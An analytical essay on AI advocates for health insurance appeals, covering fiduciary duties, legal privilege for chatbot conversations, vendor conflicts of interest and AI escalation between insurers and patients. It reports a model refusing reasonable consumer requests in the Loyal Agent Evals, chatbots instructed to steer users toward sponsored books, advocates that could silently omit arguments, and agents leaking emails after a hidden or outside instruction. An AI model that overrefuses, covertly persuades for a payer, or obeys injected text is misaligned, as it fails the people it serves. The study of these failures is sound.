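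Cheong and colleagues conclude that undivided loyalty to the user is impossible. It would require removing the developer's safeguards, which would produce what other researchers call an "AI henchman" that carries out illegal orders. They add that outsiders can also take control, because a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. A sentence hidden in an insurer's PDF might work as a command. In one incident they cite, AI agents released 124 emails containing material such as medical records and bank details after someone other than their owner called the request urgent.

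The argument about safeguards goes too far, because lawyers also follow rules their clients did not choose, and a lawyer who refuses to forge a medical record is not considered disloyal. An advocate is disloyal when a competing interest distorts its advice. An AI advocate can therefore follow a safety rule that applies to every user and remain loyal, but not an instruction to steer patients towards the deployer's paid service.

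More seriously, patients can't tell which of these is happening. A client can ask a lawyer who pays them and why they gave certain advice, but a patient can't read the deployer's instructions, and a model's explanation of its advice may not match what produced that advice, as Cheong and colleagues document. Hidden commands also remain a risk, though that is mostly a failure of security and competence.

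Erickson answers the objection that software is only a tool by putting the duty on the companies that design and deploy it. This also answers much of the objection about several masters, since the law already divides duties among companies that serve the same client. Cheong and colleagues mention the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets.

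Dividing the duty fairly would still take care, because the developer of a general model may not know that a user is appealing a denial, while the deployer of an appeal tool does. It seems reasonable to hold the deployer responsible for the advice, and the developer responsible for what it alone controls, such as its own use of the data and any commercial preference it has trained into the model.

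### Two proposals for fiduciary status

Genasci Smith and colleagues published their proposal in August 2026. It would bind developers and deployers when an AI agent acts for a consumer with delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. It would start in sectors that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance. The companies would have four obligations:

- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
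- not to steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- to use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- to get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

An appeal tool would have to ask before filing anything or signing for the patient. This requirement would address a weakness in the systems that Vasudevan and colleagues tested, which often mishandled consent.

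The proposal might not cover the most common kind of help. Genasci Smith and colleagues distinguish agents, which act, from chatbots, which return text and wait for the user. A patient who asks ChatGPT for a letter and sends it personally has arguably delegated the writing but no authority to act. Erickson's version would cover that patient because it bases the duty on how companies design conversational systems. Under it, a company whose system presents itself as an attentive adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities, including protecting privacy and disclosing conflicts of interest. But this test could cover almost any friendly chatbot on any subject, and it might miss a bare form that produces appeal letters, even though people rely on it just as much. For appeals, it would be better to apply the duty whenever a system selects arguments for a particular person's case, whoever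 sends the letter.

Genasci Smith and colleagues take their model from ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. ERISA also shows the limits of the fiduciary label, because insurers that decide claims under employer plans are often fiduciaries of the patients they refuse. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an insurer that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest. The Court told judges to weigh the conflict as one factor, but let the insurer keep both roles.

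Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, is the closest thing in Congress to the proposal. It would require providers of AI agents to register with the FTC and would prohibit agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment.

### How a patient could prove disloyalty

Suppose a deployer secretly tells its model to recommend the insurer's first offer, and the patient takes this for cautious advice. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that most breaches would be hidden like this and that each would do the user little harm, so private lawsuits would not be enough. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including major departures from users' instructions. But a company would have to notice the breach and admit it, which seems unlikely if the disloyalty was deliberate.

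The logs that Cheong and colleagues propose would help more. They would record which company shaped the system's behaviour at each stage, and when a company's rule or commercial incentive overrode the user's goal. The patient's lawyer could use them to find the instruction to recommend first offers. Cheong and colleagues also suggest that courts could shift the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. A deployer that had kept no logs would then have to show that its advice was honest. However, the logs would contain sensitive medical details, so they would also create a confidentiality problem.

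### Four hard cases

A patient who can walk 200 metres wants the appeal to say 50. *Agents Aren't Agents* discusses a similar request, from a house seller who wants to hide a crack. A human agent would refuse partly for fear of losing a licence, while a model refuses only if its developer has trained it to. The advocate should refuse the patient's request because it owes the reviewer honesty. Loyalty doesn't require the lie, since an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, but it doesn't always forbid the lie either, since an undetected one might get the patient the treatment. The advocate should tell the patient that it won't write 50, because an agent who declines an instruction has to tell the client. It can then ask about pain, bad days and what happens after 200 metres, and the answers may make a strong, truthful appeal.

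As in the earlier example, a 5% chance of recovering $2,000 does not justify a $130 appeal. But if the treatment is worth $40,000 to the patient, a 5% chance of getting it is worth $2,000. A loyal advocate gives its estimate and lets the patient decide, then writes the best honest appeal it can if the patient goes ahead. A supplier paid per appeal might exaggerate the odds, and one that advertises its success rate might turn the case away. Both would be disloyal unless the supplier was open about its reason. An honest estimate that turns out to be wrong is at most a failure of competence.

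An insurer might offer a patient $600 towards a $2,000 bill to drop the dispute. If the patient has a 35% chance of recovering the full amount and $130 in remaining costs, continuing is worth $570 on average, slightly less than the offer. If the offer were $400, continuing would be better on average, but a patient whose rent is due might sensibly take the money. The model rules for lawyers leave this decision to the client, and an AI advocate should do the same. In insurance appeals, the "offer" is often a different treatment, as it was for a quarter of those who challenged prior authorization denials in the Commonwealth Fund's survey. If an advocate records such an offer as a win and closes the case, the patient doesn't get to decide whether to accept it.

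**A forbidden argument.** An insurer denies coverage for a drug that a specialist prescribed above the approved dose. Published studies support the higher dose, and it is lawful to cite them in the appeal, but the developer's rules stop the model from recommending doses above the label. Following the rule isn't disloyal if it exists for safety and applies to everyone. Leaving out the argument without telling the patient is a serious failure, because the patient will think the appeal is complete and may lose the chance to add the argument later. The advocate should tell the patient what it cannot write and refer them to the specialist while there is still time. A model may not notice its own omissions, so the deployer should test for them before offering to handle these denials. If the developer had adopted the rule to please an insurer, the same omission would be a clear breach of loyalty.

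### What patients tell a chatbot

The patient who asked for 50 metres has left a record of the request. Loyalty includes keeping a client's information confidential, but a supplier's promise to do so does not stop a court from ordering it to hand over the conversation. The patient needs a legal protection against disclosure to prevent that. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit.

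In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York federal court case, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work out his defence without being asked to by his lawyers, and later shared the results with them. Rakoff gave three reasons for refusing the privilege. The first two were that Claude is not a lawyer and that its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose users' data. The third, which he thought a closer call, was that Heppner was not seeking legal advice in the relevant sense. Because he had acted on his own initiative, he had to have wanted that advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. The conversations weren't work product because no lawyer had prepared or requested them. Rakoff left open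 whether the result would change if a lawyer had told the client to use Claude.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and a threat to the legal help AI can provide. They read it as removing the privilege even from a defendant who used an AI translator, which would be especially hard on people who can't talk to their lawyers without translation.

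People without lawyers have done better in civil cases. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, a Michigan magistrate judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material in *Warner v. Gilbarco* a week before Rakoff's written opinion, describing AI programs as "tools, not persons". The distinction matters because sharing work product usually forfeits its protection only if doing so makes an opponent likely to get it.

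Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, extended similar protection to Archie Morgan, who was suing a former employer for discrimination without a lawyer. The federal rule for civil cases covers material prepared by a party, and a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate. Dominguez Braswell also rejected the idea that people give up all privacy when they use a service that stores their data, since that would apply to anyone with a Gmail account. But she required Morgan to name any AI tool he had used on the employer's confidential documents, and barred him from putting those documents into ordinary chatbots. She acknowledged that this disadvantages people who cannot afford business accounts with stronger contracts. Patients can still upload their own medical records, but a similar order could keep them from using a cheap tool to analyse an insurer's internal files.

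State courts followed in June. A Texas business court held that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations could be work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The next day, in *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) quashed subpoenas that one side had sent directly to an AI provider to obtain a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). An opponent might therefore seek a user's records from the provider, and a loyal provider would at least warn the user in time to object.

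These are mostly narrow decisions by trial courts, as Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) stresses, and the ones that favoured AI users rest on work product, not privilege. A patient writing a first internal appeal may not expect a lawsuit, so the conversation with the AI might not be protected as preparation for one. The danger is smaller in ERISA cases, where the judge often looks only at the insurer's file, than in lawsuits that allow a wider search for evidence.

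Deleting the conversation does not reliably solve the problem. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have erased, including logs that users had asked it to delete, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). A person who already expects a lawsuit may also have a duty to preserve relevant chats.

Making suppliers fiduciaries would solve only part of the problem. It would limit what they could choose to share, and a stricter privacy policy would weaken one of Rakoff's reasons. But he also relied on the view that privilege requires a trusting *human* relationship with a licensed professional who is subject to discipline. A company with a duty of loyalty would still not be a lawyer, so protecting a patient's conversations during an internal appeal would probably require a separate statute.

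## Conflicts of interest in advocates supplied by vendors

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The shopper may never learn about the lower price. A patient with an AI advocate could be in the same position, because the supplier's income may depend on whether the patient appeals, which drug the appeal asks for, or how soon the dispute ends.

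Such a conflict of interest creates a risk of harm but does not prove that harm has occurred. No public evidence has emerged that Claimable or Fight Health Insurance has changed its advice to suit a payer. Each way of paying for an advocate could bias a different decision.

### When the patient pays

Claimable charged patients $39.95 per appeal plus shipping when it launched, and the price has since risen to about $50. A flat fee gives the supplier no reason to prefer one drug to another or to recommend a low settlement, but it can distort the decision to appeal. Because software makes each extra letter cheap to produce, the supplier earns about as much from a hopeless case as from a strong one. If a patient has a 2% chance of getting a $1,000 bill cancelled, the appeal is worth $20 on average, so only the supplier gains when it sells for $50. The supplier also has little reason to obtain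 a missing test result or explain external review once it has sent the letter.

A supplier that takes a share of the recovery earns nothing from a lost appeal, so it has a reason to turn hopeless cases away. But its interests can conflict with the patient's over when to settle. Suppose a supplier takes 25% of whatever a patient recovers on a $2,000 bill, and the insurer offers $1,000. If the patient accepts, the supplier gets $250 at once. Continuing would have a 75% chance of recovering the full amount but would cost the supplier $200 in staff time, leaving it an average of $175. The supplier therefore does better by recommending the offer, even though the patient would keep $750 from the settlement and an average of $1,125 from continuing. AI could reduce this conflict if it cut the cost of continuing to, say, $20, because the supplier would then also earn more on average by continuing.

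Percentage fees can be large. Claimable rejects them, saying that getting care shouldn't cost a fortune. VetClaims.ai, which sells AI help with veterans' benefits, claims on its *Pricing* page that competitors' variable fees can reach $20,000, though it has an interest in the comparison. State rules can affect the percentage a law firm charges, as Labaton explains in its *FAQ* about the firm's online claims service.

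A vendor that charges by subscription earns more the longer a dispute lasts. Dot & Cross' *FAQ* lists a $29 monthly plan that covers insurance denials among other disputes, and a $79 plan that adds a human paralegal's review of any letter. A vendor with this kind of pricing might suggest another round of letters to someone who should go straight to external review or give up. It could also exaggerate the need for paralegal review to sell the more expensive plan, and a patient would struggle to tell this from good advice.

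### When a clinic or drugmaker pays

Fight Health Insurance at first earned its founder, Holden Karau, nothing, according to the podcast An Arm and a Leg. By October 2025, it was still free to patients but charged medical practices, health systems and drugmakers' patient-access teams for its professional version, Fight Paperwork, Managed Healthcare Executive reported. Patient-access teams help people get insurance coverage for their company's drugs.

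A clinic, like a hospital's billing office, usually wants the same approval as the patient, but it has the strongest reason to appeal denials of its own best-paid services. It may earn nothing if the patient gets a walker from a medical supplier or the same scan for less elsewhere. This conflict could affect which denials its advocate appeals and whether the advocate mentions a cheaper provider.

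In April 2026, PYMNTS reported that Claimable had also signed four deals with drugmakers, and that an early investor thought selling only to patients would not work at scale. In a press release that month, Claimable (2026) announced a platform for drugmakers, health systems, pharmacies and patient support services. The platform was already running in ten programmes, for treatments that more than a million people use. Patients can reach it through a link or a referral from a support team, and Claimable supplies its business customers with branded web pages.

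Drugmakers also buy this kind of help from other companies. CoverMyMeds' *BIOPHARMA SOLUTIONS* offers drug brands support with prior authorization appeals as part of a wider service that more than 650 brands use. For one women's health drug, CoverMyMeds reports that insurers' approval rate for claims was 21 percentage points higher when it supported the doctors' offices. This is the vendor's own figure, and the offices that used the support may have differed from those that did not.

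This money can do patients a lot of good. Bryan Kopsick, the golf caddy with Crohn's disease, wanted to stay on Remicade because it worked, and its manufacturer wanted to keep selling it, so a free appeal would have served them both.

When a drugmaker supplies a patient's AI advocate, the company's interests conflict with the patient's if a cheaper drug would work as well. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover the company's expensive drug for a newly diagnosed patient but would cover a cheaper one right away, and the two drugs work equally well for most people. An appeal might take 30 days and then fail. An advocate loyal to the patient would suggest asking the doctor about the cheaper drug first, but the drugmaker earns nothing from that advice. The conflict could affect the advocate's advice on whether to appeal and which treatment to argue for. The advocate could favor the drugmaker without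 lying, by writing an accurate letter for the expensive drug and never mentioning the cheaper one.

Sometimes the patient and the drugmaker agree, and other people bear the cost. If the patient pays the same amount for either drug, the patient has no reason to mind which one the insurer buys, but the other members of the plan do because their premiums cover the difference in price. A duty of loyalty to the patient would not solve this problem.

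In most cases a doctor has already prescribed the drug, which limits how far an advocate can steer the patient. Drugmakers' money may have more influence over which appeal tools exist. Claimable helps patients appeal for treatments for conditions such as asthma, obesity, diabetes and autoimmune disorders. Insurers often refuse to cover these drugs, so patients need the help, but the drugs' manufacturers can also afford to pay for it. John, who wanted more physical therapy for his shoulder, has no drugmaker to pay for his appeal.

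### Advertising and data

Advertisers could pay for the general chatbots that many patients use. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI platforms, warns that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well. Drugmakers, law firms and insurers could buy advertisements, which might affect the treatment a patient asks for, the paid service they choose, or whether they appeal.

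An advocate can also encounter advertisements even if its vendor sells no advertising. A version for AI agents of Semuels's TIME magazine guide, *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (2026), opens with a labelled advertisement for the Project Management Institute, a professional body. The advertisement looks like a reference sheet, with tables of facts and a claim that people with the institute's certificate have median salaries 16% higher than their peers'. An AI system looking for advice on appeals would read it before the guide. This advertisement is harmless to patients, but a drugmaker could use the same neutral format. Advertisements might also reach advocates through the servers that connect AI agents to outside tools, which *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines.

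Appeal files are also valuable because they record a patient's diagnosis, the drugs that failed and the insurer's reason for refusing. Claimable gives its business customers a dashboard of aggregate data, without patients' identities, on denials, outcomes and how many patients appeal. Karau says Fight Paperwork could give its clients a similar overview of insurers' decisions. Selling individual records would be much more serious, and neither company's published description of its business includes it.

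A supplier that earns money from data has a reason to ask patients for details that the appeal doesn't need, and someone filling in a medical questionnaire can't easily tell which questions are unnecessary. Claimable also compares what patients report with federal data on drug side effects. This could protect patients, but it is a second use for information they gave to win an appeal.

### Suppliers that also work for the insurer

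A supplier that sold an appeals service to patients and claims software to insurers would know how both sides work. It could press a patient's case less hard by leaving out the argument that most often defeats the insurer, its larger customer. It could also use successful appeals to show the insurer how to write denials that are harder to overturn. Patients would struggle to notice a weakened appeal, because a letter can read well without its best argument.

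Claimable's press release does not list insurers among its customers. But companies that make general models sell to many kinds of businesses, so the same model may draft both a denial and the appeal against it. This is a small problem if the insurer and the patient have separate data and instructions, but a serious one if a specialised company adjusts both systems and can see how each performs.

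The conflict is greatest when the decision-maker supplies the advocate. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, from the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, a group critical of insurers, describes patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group. The technology in the filings could write prior authorization requests, approve or deny them, automatically appeal the denials and review those appeals. Patents do not show that anyone has used the technology.

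Automatic appeals might fix billing errors quickly, but in a real dispute the insurer would be choosing the arguments against itself. This conflict would put every decision in the appeal at risk. The insurer could concede cheap cases, argue expensive ones weakly and never tell the patient that external review is available.

### Experiments with sponsored chatbots

Models can be very effective at promoting a sponsor's products when instructed to. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue "sponsored", so these books were no better on average than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether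 they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
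| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Showing sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion changed the choice of about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective but harder to notice. The five models did not differ significantly, so a patient could not avoid the problem by choosing a tool built on another of these models.

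Participants could also swap their book for $1. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. The share who kept it was only about 5 percentage points lower after they learned which books were sponsored. They may have been content with a book that was as good as any other. A patient who learned that a cheaper drug would have worked might be much less forgiving.

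Choosing a free book is largely a matter of taste, and the stakes are low. Patients might be harder to steer because a doctor has already named a drug, or easier because they know less about drugs than regular readers know about books. The experiment also tested models that were explicitly told to persuade, so it shows what a supplier could do, not what appeal companies are doing.

An advocate could be biased without giving noticeably worse answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a chatbot to insert personalised advertisements lowered its scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

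### The Loyal Agent Evals

A supplier could instead instruct its model to be loyal to the user. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for a Stanford research group. The model's instructions set out duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, along with the user's spending limit and approved sellers. The test had 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Software checked for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a second model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the one Greenwood expected.

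Of GPT-4o's answers, 33 of the 40 for consumers passed, as did all seven for businesses. The seven consumer answers that failed all refused reasonable requests. For example, the model declined to recommend a restaurant or estimate the value of a used Honda, because it treated limits on what it could buy as limits on everything it could do. An appeal tool with the same fault might refuse to discuss a cheaper drug on the grounds that its job is to write appeals.

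The results provide much less evidence about conflicts of interest. Only three scenarios had a payment conflict that the software could score. The model passed all three, but a model that failed such tests 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all three (0.37³). One of the passes is debatable. Greenwood expected the model to disclose a seller's commission when it recommended televisions, but the published extract from the model's answer doesn't mention one.

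An earlier version of the software counted scenarios without any conflict as passes. Greenwood corrected this and reported the much smaller number of real tests. The evaluation is most useful as a method that others could apply to appeals, using many more conflicts and current models.

Greenwood also reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no defined duties of loyalty in any of them. But a company that builds a product on one of these models can promise more in its own contract. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept strict duties of confidentiality, because the firms could not use their products otherwise. An appeal company could also promise to tell patients about any cheaper covered treatment it finds. Patients might then be able to enforce the promise, and outsiders could test whether the company keeps it.

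### What each remedy would catch

Disclosure is most useful before a patient chooses a tool, because a patient who knows that a drugmaker pays for the appeal can use another service or ask the doctor about alternatives. A notice during the conversation may do little. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 12 points. Patients also cannot tell from a label what the advocate left out.

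Patients may be able to protect themselves by asking for a table of all the treatments the plan covers, with their evidence, cost and waiting time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. Adding a user prompt of about 20 words removed the sponsor's advantage in every model, except for harmful products. This works only if the patient thinks to ask, and it could fail if the supplier has told the model to leave out competitors.

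Bans can stop a payment before it influences anyone. California and Massachusetts prohibit coupons for prescription drugs when a generic equivalent is available, as KFF's *TrumpRx* explains. A similar rule could stop drugmakers from funding appeals for brand-name drugs that have generic equivalents. It would cover the clearest conflicts, but not those in most step therapy disputes, where the cheaper drug may be a different medicine and the patient and insurer disagree about whether it would work as well.

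Banning all payments from drugmakers would cover those disputes too. But if Claimable's investor is right that patients' fees alone cannot support the business, many patients could lose a useful service. Advertising bans also have gaps. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which *Monetizing Intelligence* mentions, would prohibit chatbot advertising to minors, but most people who appeal are adults.

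A rule could forbid companies from selling both appeal tools to patients and claims software to insurers. This would remove the incentive to protect insurers, the larger customers, and make it harder for patients' information to reach them. It would not address conflicts of interest involving drugmakers. The rule should apply to companies that build appeal tools, not to every developer of a general model. Otherwise, patients might lose access to the best models because insurers also use them.

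Independent audits could catch steering that a patient would never notice. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes proposals for "agent audits" and simulated tests. An auditor could invent pairs of patients who are identical except that one seeks a sponsor's drug and the other a competitor's, then check whether the tool mentions cheaper alternatives equally often to both groups. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take about 390 simulated patients in each group, which is easy to do with software.

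The auditor would have to test the finished product, because the bias may lie in the supplier's instructions and not in the model. The auditor should also repeat the tests without warning, since a supplier can change those instructions overnight. Even a thorough audit of the advice would not detect the sale of data or bias in appeals that the company never offers to write.

Public funding would remove the need for patients' fees, drugmakers' money and advertising. Some states already provide free material that an AI advocate could use. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Medical Appeals Tool Kit* includes sample letters for several kinds of denial, and the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner offers example letters and help from insurance experts. But states also help pay for Medicaid and for their own employees' health coverage. In appeals over that coverage, a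 state advocate would work against the state's budget, so it would need independent management.

Non-profit status is a weaker safeguard, because a charity can depend on the same companies. The campaign group Patients For Affordable Drugs (2021) cites a patient charity that settled charges of helping drugmakers pay kickbacks in Medicare. The insurer Oscar Health has accused a non-profit of promising people free insurance if they took HIV drugs they did not need, and says the scheme produced $49 million in claims (Romero, 2026, *An 86-year-old got HIV drugs she allegedly never needed. The tab*). This is only the insurer's allegation, and it does not involve AI.

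Patients For Affordable Drugs accepts no money from organisations that profit from developing or distributing prescription drugs. A non-profit appeal service could adopt a similar rule, though it would then need another way to pay for its software and staff.

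## Escalation when both sides use AI

An insurer can respond to AI-written appeals with AI of its own. The sixth premise of the argument for AI advocates is that this response does not cancel the appellant's gain. Whether that is true depends on the kind of escalation. People may file more appeals, each dispute may go through more rounds of refusal and reply, or both sides may put more effort into each round, with longer letters and closer checks of the file. More appeals are welcome if they correct wrong denials. But extra rounds delay treatment, and extra effort achieves little if the two sides offset each other.

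### A model of the contest

Economists use contest models to study lawsuits, lobbying and other rivalries in which each side pays for its effort whether or not it wins. In the standard version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so an appellant who puts in x units against an insurer's y wins with probability x/(x + y). A unit might be a page of argument or a search for a relevant study. Each unit costs the appellant c₁ and the insurer c₂, and winning is worth V to either side.

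The appellant keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected winnings, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = c₁. For the insurer, the condition is V × x/(x + y)² = c₂. Dividing the first equation by the second gives y/x = c₁/c₂, so if a unit costs the appellant nine times as much, the insurer puts in nine times the effort. The appellant's chance of winning is therefore

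p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

Each side spends V × p × (1 − p). Subtracting this from the appellant's expected winnings, V × p, leaves an expected gain of V × p². If V is $10,000, the results are:

| | Unit cost to appellant and insurer | Appellant's chance | Spending by each side | Appellant's expected gain | Total units of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | $9 and $1 | 10% | $900 | $100 | 1,000 |
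| Only the appellant uses AI | $1 and $1 | 50% | $2,500 | $2,500 | 5,000 |
| AI cuts both costs tenfold | $0.90 and $0.10 | 10% | $900 | $100 | 10,000 |

An AI advocate is very valuable to an appellant when the other side has none. It also makes the contest closer, so extra effort pays off more, and the two sides now spend $5,000 arguing over $10,000. If both sides get the same improvement, the appellant's odds and spending return to where they started. The only change is that the reviewer has ten times as much material to read, and the model doesn't count the reviewer's time.

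Filing also has a fixed cost, such as the cost of collecting records, that doesn't depend on how hard the appellant argues. If this is $200 before AI, an appeal with an expected gain of $100 isn't worth filing. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $20 and both unit costs tenfold, the same appeal is worth $80 after all costs, so the patient files, still with a 10% chance of winning. The smallest denial worth appealing falls from $20,000 to $2,000. More people win because more people appeal, much as self-represented lawsuits in US courts roughly doubled while the odds of winning barely changed.

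The model assumes that both sides know each other's costs, choose their effort once and can afford whatever they choose, but a patient may not have $900 to spend. It also assumes they value winning equally. If the treatment is worth $40,000 to the patient but costs the insurer $10,000, the patient will try harder, and the patient's chance of winning at the original unit costs rises from 10% to about 31%. The model fits an external review or a lawsuit better than an internal appeal, where the insurer is also the judge and can end the contest by paying.

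### Adding the merits

The least realistic assumption is that only effort counts. A simple correction multiplies the appellant's effort by a weight, m, for the strength of the case. The chance of winning, p, becomes m × c₂/(m × c₂ + c₁), and the expected gain is still V × p². A strong case might have m = 9 and a weak one m = 1/9.

| Unit cost to appellant and insurer | Strong case | Weak case |
|---|---|---|
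| $9 and $1 | 50% | 1% |
| $1 and $1 | 90% | 10% |
| $0.90 and $0.10 | 50% | 1% |

The merits alone determine the odds when both sides have equal costs. If AI cuts both sides' costs by the same proportion, the insurer keeps its original advantage, so a patient with a strong case still loses half the time.

Some evidence is so strong that the insurer's effort hardly matters. If a missing test result proves that the patient meets the coverage criteria, its weight might be 1,000, and the patient would win 99% of the time even at the original costs. An insurer cannot easily cancel the benefit of an advocate that finds such a document, but it can cancel the benefit of polished prose much more easily, by polishing its own letters or learning to ignore style.

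### AI on both sides of the claim

In 2024, state insurance regulators surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states and found that 84% used AI for some operational purpose, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Those purposes include marketing, fraud detection and decisions about care. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* reports that 68% said they used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, while only nine insurers said they used it or were considering it to deny them. The article gives those nine as 12%, which fits if the percentage counts only the roughly 78 insurers that use AI.

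These are the insurers' own answers. An insurer could truthfully say that AI does not deny requests even if AI selects the evidence its doctors read before denying one.

Mello and colleagues studied both sides in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. They found that most AI vendors sell either to insurers or to doctors and hospitals, though some sell a shared system to both. Tools for doctors and hospitals collect records, fill in forms, draft appeals and predict which denials an insurer will reverse.

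Predicting appeal outcomes from an insurer's past behaviour could encourage wrongful denials. A tool that does this will advise against appealing the kinds of denials that the insurer usually upholds, even if they are wrong, which gives the insurer a reason to keep issuing them. An AI advocate that estimates a patient's odds from past results would have the same fault.

No research has compared denials, or wrongful denials, in insurers' reviews with and without AI, according to the Health Affairs study quoted in Becker's *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. Insurers also have not disclosed how long their staff spend on the files they deny.

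### Reports of "bot wars"

The main evidence that disputes now take more rounds comes from a January 2026 workshop described in Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026). Leaders from insurers, hospitals, technology companies and federal agencies spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed. Several said they had seen "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One healthcare provider complained that its review queue keeps growing because bots can keep sending questions indefinitely.

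The institute cites estimates that each submission costs an insurer $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30, or $60 to $80 together. If AI halved those costs but doubled the number of submissions per request, the total would be unchanged and the patient would probably wait longer. The workshop found no evidence that AI has lowered costs across the whole system, but that finding rests on the impressions of a selected group, and nobody counted the rounds of submissions per request.

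Fawad Butt, a former chief data officer at UnitedHealthcare, told Healthcare Brew that insurers face a "deluge of appeals" from software that "keeps appealing everything". Butt co-founded a company that sells AI agents to insurers and providers, so he profits if both sides believe they need them.

Medical billing provides better evidence that insurers respond to the other side's AI. Hospitals use AI scribes, which write up a patient's visit and help turn it into a bill. After one hospital system adopted a scribe, visits billed at the highest level of complexity rose by 5%, and revenue rose by about $1,000 a month per provider. Centene's chief executive, Sarah London, said in 2025 that as hospitals added AI to their billing, the company was adding AI to its payment checks to keep pace. Some insurers also began to lower the payment level of complex bills automatically. Axios' *Future of Health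 Care* (2026) reports that as of April 2026 there was no good data on how much billing had increased in 2025.

The cuts may also fall on doctors who never adopted AI, who the institute notes are disproportionately in small, rural and independent practices. The same could happen with appeals. Dan, who wrote his own appeal for a knee scan, was no worse off when Ruth used an AI advocate. But if many letters like Ruth's lead the insurer to demand more documents from everyone, Dan will be worse off than if nobody had used AI.

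### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate leads a proposed class action, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, which alleges that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

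UnitedHealth agrees that nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the estimate to plan discharges and to help choose when to review a patient's coverage. It says coordinators can approve care, but only physicians deny it, and they do so without relying on nH Predict.

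HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's estimates, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the program could have largely determined when coverage ended even though a physician signed every denial.

The 90% error rate that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which bases it on the share of *appealed* denials that UnitedHealth reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the number provides almost no information about the other denials.

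A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the contractor that runs the program, in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone.

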